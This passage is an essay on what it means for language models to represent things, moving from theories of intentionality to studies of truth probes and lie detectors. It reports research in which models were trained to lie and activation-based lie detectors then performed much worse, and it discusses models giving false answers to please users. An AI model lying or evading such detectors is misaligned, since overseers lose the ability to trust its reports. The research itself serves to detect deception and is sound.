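Some philosophers think these causal stories leave out consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of this view. On the weak version, some mental states are about things because of what it is like to have them, and information and functions could explain the rest. On the strong version, all intentionality consists in conscious experience. Most defenders prefer a moderate version, on which any other intentionality depends at least partly on the conscious kind.

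One argument for the moderate version starts from how definite our thoughts are. You can think about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts, though the two are always in the same place. You can also mean *plus* rather than *quus*, an operation Saul Kripke invented that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as if they meant quus. According to the argument, no physical or functional fact about them could settle which they mean, but consciousness can, because thinking about rabbits feels different from thinking about rabbit parts.

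This is a more general form of the problem of what the frog's state represents, and no theory of functions has solved it to everyone's satisfaction. It is unclear whether consciousness does better. Many philosophers doubt that there is a special experience of thinking about rabbits. Even if there is a feeling of meaning *plus*, it is hard to see how that feeling could determine the right answers to sums the person has never considered. The argument also has a contentious consequence, because if all the physical facts together leave content open and consciousness settles it, then consciousness must be something over and above the physical facts.

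Another argument concerns a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that gives it the same stimulation an ordinary brain receives. If the ordinary person believes that she is sipping a drink on a beach, the brain in the vat seems to believe this too, though there is no beach. If so, information about referents is unnecessary for content as well as insufficient. Someone who thinks content depends on functions can partly agree. A brain removed from a body last week would keep its history, and so its functions. A brain that had always been in the vat is more like Swampman, the duplicate made by lightning, and intuitions about it are just as open to dispute.

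On the moderate version, a language model that isn't conscious has no content of its own, but it might still have content that depends on conscious beings. Uriah Kriegel, for instance, thinks that unconscious states can get content from how an ideal rational interpreter would understand them. But *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the theory a "nonstarter" as a general account of intentionality, and unconscious states are an obvious difficulty, since a person in dreamless sleep still believes that grass is green.

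Finding that a model is conscious might not settle what its words mean to it. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, imagines a person who copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without being able to read them. The copier is conscious and acts on purpose, but the signs mean nothing to them. The example shows that a conscious chatbot could write "Madrid" without thinking of the city. It doesn't refute the consciousness-based theories, because the copier's experience is still about something: the shapes on the page.

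### A body with something at stake

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) summarises enactive theories, a family of views in cognitive science, as holding that meaning emerges from an organism's need to maintain itself. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs food to survive. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings, but its survival doesn't depend on the room's temperature.

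This view is attractive because it explains for whom an error is bad. A chatbot's false answer about a drug dose can harm the patient but not the model. Cojocariu's complaint that language models get their standard of success from human raters has a similar basis. Information and a history of training would then be insufficient for meaning, even together. Many enactivists go further and deny that organisms need internal representations, which makes information about referents unnecessary too.

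Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient, because what matters is how training selected the system's states. The honeybee supports their view. A worker that stings a mammal usually dies, yet stinging is the sting's function, so a part can have a function that works against the individual's survival. An enactivist could reasonably answer that the sting protects the colony, which is alive and can die. But this answer allows the standard of success for a bee's parts to come from something larger than the bee. The enactivist then has to explain why the standard for a model's states can't come from the people who train it.

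The two approaches may also overlap. One of Shea's sources of function is a behaviour's contribution to an organism's survival. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* suggests that any system that regulates itself well must have a model of its environment, in a sense of "model" derived from the system's dynamics.

Enactive theories of language add further conditions. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) takes three from the work of Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann: a body, participation in an activity that more than one party regulates, and precariousness, which means that the outcome affects whether the agent can continue. The paper classifies agents without bodies that play strategic games in words as meeting only the second condition, and simulated organisms that maintain themselves but don't use language as meeting the first and third. It proposes that an artificial agent could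 meet all three if what happened in each conversation changed its simulated body and so affected what it did later.

Those who require a living body will object that nothing dies when a simulated body runs down, much as Searle objected that a simulated storm leaves no one wet. A robot that has to find its own power is a harder case for them, because its battery really can run out. Current chatbots are far from either case. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives chatbots a smaller role, in which a model has no intentionality of its own but helps produce meaning in its exchanges with a user. On that view, what a conversation means doesn't depend on finding a representation inside the model.

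## What should we say when a model is reported to represent something?

The claim that a language model "represents truth" can mean several things, each of which needs its own evidence. It may mean that a probe can separate true statements from false ones using the model's activations, that the model relies on this difference when it answers, or that training gave some internal state the function of tracking truth.

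| Claim about a state and a property X | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The state carries information about X | A probe predicts X on new items better than the wording alone does. The result holds only for the kinds of item tested. |
| The model uses this information | Changing the state changes the output as a change in X should, and leaves other properties alone. |
| The state has the function of tracking X | The training history shows that the state persisted because it matched X, and not just something that usually goes with X. |

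Carrying information, being used by the system and having a function are separate properties, and none guarantees the others. Tree rings carry information that the tree doesn't use, a network formed by accident can use states that have no function, and a jammed fuel gauge has a function but carries no information. Philosophers disagree about which combination amounts to representing X, so saying which of these properties is being claimed is more informative than saying that a model represents X.

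### Do models have a state for truth?

If a model had a state that marked statements as true or false, and used it in choosing what to print, researchers might be able to detect when the model printed a statement that the state marked as false. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported promising probes for such a state. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a version of LLaMA with 33 billion weights and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

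Depending on the layer, probes trained on other subjects classified 81% to 83% of the original scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones, where guessing would get about half right. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%. At 37%, the probe's output still carried some information about truth, because it was wrong more often than guessing would be, but the same output tended to indicate truth in the original statements and falsehood in the negated ones.

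They also tested a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It gives a statement the score p⁺ and its negation the score p⁻, and trains the probe to minimise the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is lower when the scores add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also minimises this quantity, and it is right only about half the time. In two of the three layers tested, the probes learned something very close to this, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%.

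Better training data might cure the trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann had a more general worry, which is that researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and on those statements truth coincides with properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "true and socially acceptable to assert". Requiring a probe to be coherent doesn't exclude these properties, because for any statement x

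P(x is true and commonly believed) + P(x is false or not commonly believed) = 1

Later results on negation were better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the failure depends at least partly on the model. But success meant only doing better than chance, which is a low standard for a lie detector. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) had reported a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling simple true statements from false ones.

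### Truth, opinion or approval?

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed three tests in which the true answer lacks an advantage that it usually has. In the first, examples in the prompt make a false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the prompt gives the model a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, above "[11]".

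The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

| What the researchers trained the probe on | Likelihood | Character's belief | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements of fact, in a chat | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
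| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Pairs of truthful and dishonest replies | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Facts, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and nearly all of them ranked a false answer that followed the instruction above a true one that didn't. The new probe passed because its training data included cases in which the answer that followed the instruction was likely but false. It also scored 0.98 on prompts to play someone like a flat-earther, where the true and false answers both followed the prompt. von Klinski and colleagues expect to find more confusions of this kind. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three tests but scored only 0.17 on the role-play prompts.

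Raters reward following instructions, among other things, so the third test comes closest to separating truth from a rater's approval. It doesn't cover falsehoods that raters sincerely believe. For the tests with flat-earthers and similar characters, the researchers discarded every question that the model got wrong in its ordinary role as an assistant. That suits their purpose of detecting departures from the model's usual answers. But on the remaining questions, the truth is also the assistant's usual answer, and probably what most educated people and raters would accept.

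Common myths would be a better test. Suppose a probe classifies "Bats are blind" as true. The state it reads may track popular opinion, or it may track truth and be wrong about bats, which is the disjunction problem again. One myth wouldn't be enough to tell which, but several hundred might be. If the state matched popular myths even where the model gives the right answer when writing a textbook entry, popular opinion would be the better hypothesis.

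The state may also track whatever answer suits the conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers. It reversed when the prompt declared that it was "opposite day". They then fitted a direction that worked with or without that prompt. In one conversation about the model's consciousness and another about chakras, this second direction stayed roughly stable for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic under discussion. Replaying a conversation that Gemma had not produced was enough to cause the reversal. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the output of a probe that was fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and then left unchanged also followed whichever answer the model kept after the user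 spoke again.

Role-play sometimes has much less effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer as historical figures such as Darwin. Falsehoods that the figure would have believed moved only 5% of the way from the average probe score for false statements to the average for true ones. In a version of the model with broadly harmful behaviour, falsehoods about historical atrocities moved 28% of the way. When challenged, that version also stood by false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the historical figures. The two research groups used different models, prompts and probes, so it is hard to say why one found reversals and the other found little change.

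In the case of truth, the first claim in the table of evidence is well supported for simple, settled statements in capable models. The second has some support. Sturgeon and colleagues cite earlier work in which pushing activations along a "truth" direction made a model's answers more truthful. However, a direction for "what a careful assistant would say" would have the same effect, and Lampinen and colleagues found that such a push can have dramatically different effects at different points in one conversation. Nobody has established the third claim, because it depends on whether training rewarded truth or only what raters thought was true.

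Training can also weaken the connection that a probe relies on. In *Did You Lie* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving trained 13 models to lie. When a prompt tells a model to lie, lie detectors generally work better on more capable models. But every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 models trained to lie.

### When is a false answer a mistake?

Suppose one in five texts that ask whether bats can see go on to repeat the myth that they can't. A model with only pre-training minimizes its expected loss, at 0.72 bits, by giving that continuation a probability of 20%. If it gave the myth only 1%, its readers would be better informed, but its expected loss would rise to 1.34 bits. At 20%, the software that picks tokens according to the model's probabilities will print the myth about one time in five. This is not a failure of text prediction, and the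 states behind the answer may be entirely accurate about what people write.

If developers then train the model to be accurate, the same answer counts as a failure, provided that this training gives the model's states the function of tracking facts. The English sentence "Bats are blind" is false in both cases.

Even in a model trained for accuracy, a false answer doesn't always come from a state that misrepresents something. A model asked to play a flat-earther may have a state that correctly tracks the shape of the earth and still say the earth is flat as part of the role. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie, since a reader sees the same falsehood whether or not the state is wrong. That rule is sensible for a safety test, but a developer who wants to fix the answer needs to know whether it came from the state or the role. If the state is wrong, the developer has to give the model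 better information about the earth, but if the role is responsible, changing the prompt may be enough.

### Does "high risk" mean malignant?

SkinVision is an app that checks photographs of people's skin for signs of cancer. If it flags a mole, does its output mean that the mole may be malignant, or only that the photograph scores highly on some pattern? In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever ask this question about SkinVision and about SmartCredit, an imagined program that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie's bank can tell her that 550 is a poor credit score, but she wants to know what *makes* it one. The developers trained SmartCredit to reproduce the scores that human assessors gave in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same initial network could have become a program for guessing people's politics. So the initial network's structure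 can't be what makes 550 about credit, and Cappelen and Dever look for the answer outside the program, beginning with its causal history.

Suppose developers train one skin classifier to match dermatologists' opinions of photographs and another to match laboratory tests on the tissue. If dermatologists always mistake one rare cancer for a harmless mole, the first classifier is trained to repeat their mistake, just as a chatbot is trained to say that bats are blind if all its raters believe it. If function depends on training, the first classifier may only have the function of predicting a dermatologist's opinion, and it is much more plausible that the second has an output that means "malignant".

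But patients use both apps to find out whether they have cancer, and the makers sell them for that purpose. This gives both outputs the derived meaning "possibly malignant", so a missed cancer is an error in either app.

To suggest that a classifier only scores a pattern is to confuse how it reaches an answer with what the answer is about. Dermatologists also go by patterns of colour and outline, and their diagnoses are still about cancer. If most of the malignant moles in the training photographs had a ruler beside them, a state inside the network might track rulers, but the app's warning about a harmless mole next to a ruler would still be a false alarm about cancer. The same gap between output and internal states appears when Lucie points to the number 13,483 in the middle of SmartCredit's calculation, and the bank replies that the number doesn't mean anything by itself.

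### Beliefs and desires

A state that tracked truth and guided a model's answers might still not be a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four requirements, each a matter of degree. The state should be accurate on settled questions and coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations. It should also be uniform across subjects, so that the same way of reading it works for cities and numbers, and the model should use it in producing the output. Truth probes now do well on accuracy and have improved on coherence. The reversals during conversations suggest that no single way of reading the state works everywhere.

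In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein compared the evidence about language models with the main theories of representation and concluded that there is a strong case that models have internal representations. They listed five conditions for representation: a state carries information, affects the output, supports familiar patterns of reasoning, resembles the structure of what it represents, and results from a process of selection. Much of their evidence for these conditions comes from different systems. For example, the evidence about the effects of editing a state comes from Othello-GPT, and the evidence about the structure of colours comes from GPT-3. The evidence therefore gives more support to the claim that models can meet each condition than to the claim that any one state meets all five.

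Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs and desires, because on nearly every theory these require stable dispositions to act as well as representations. The best evidence for such dispositions comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise the plan when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the user's prompt supplies the goal, that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and that training may leave only a patchwork of tendencies. The objection about goals seems weak, since employees also pursue goals that others set for them, and the one about memory doesn't apply to agents that keep notes between sessions.

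Some researchers regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much that it is hard to see one goal behind it. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different answers, in which case some of them are lies. A reliable truth probe could support the second reply by finding the same state behind contradictory answers, but current probes are not reliable enough.

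### Which part of an agent has the content?

Suppose an agent has a note that your dentist's appointment is on Thursday. The dentist moves the appointment to Friday, but the agent later reads the note and declines a lunch invitation for Thursday. The language model has read the note correctly, yet something in the system misrepresents the date of the appointment.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what has representational content in systems that combine a model with memory and tools. It could be the model, the temporary state of the whole system, a planning component, or a loop of actions over time. They suggest that different components may get their content from different histories and roles.

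Interventions can help here, as they do inside a network. If we change the note to "Friday", the agent accepts the lunch. If we instead edit the model's activations once, the agent will probably go back to Thursday when it next reads the note. So the note carries the date from one session to the next. We can reasonably say that the agent represents the appointment as being on Thursday, but not that the underlying model does, since its weights contain nothing about your dentist. The model's training also can't explain by itself why the note is about the appointment, because training ended before anyone made it.

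### Contents with no human equivalent

A state may also track something for which people have no concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is possible even though people wrote the training text, because prediction and reward may favour distinctions that people have no reason to draw. A probe is a poor way to find such contents, since the researcher chooses the labels. A probe trained on the labels "true" and "false" finds whatever best fits them, even if the network divides statements differently. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem at first because they split activations into many features without using labels, but people still have to describe the features afterwards.

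The state that truth probes read might be an example. Perhaps it tracks something like "the answer that this conversation calls for", which is usually the true one. This would fit both the reversals on opposite day and the preference for a wrong sum in the right brackets. English has no word for this property, but researchers can test the description by writing new conversations that call for a false answer and predicting how the probe's reading will change. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an account of content should help us predict the effects of intervening on a state. Researchers should therefore report the longer description if it predicts the effects of new edits better than "true" does. If no description in words predicts them well, they can still report which inputs raise the state's value and which outputs change when they edit it.
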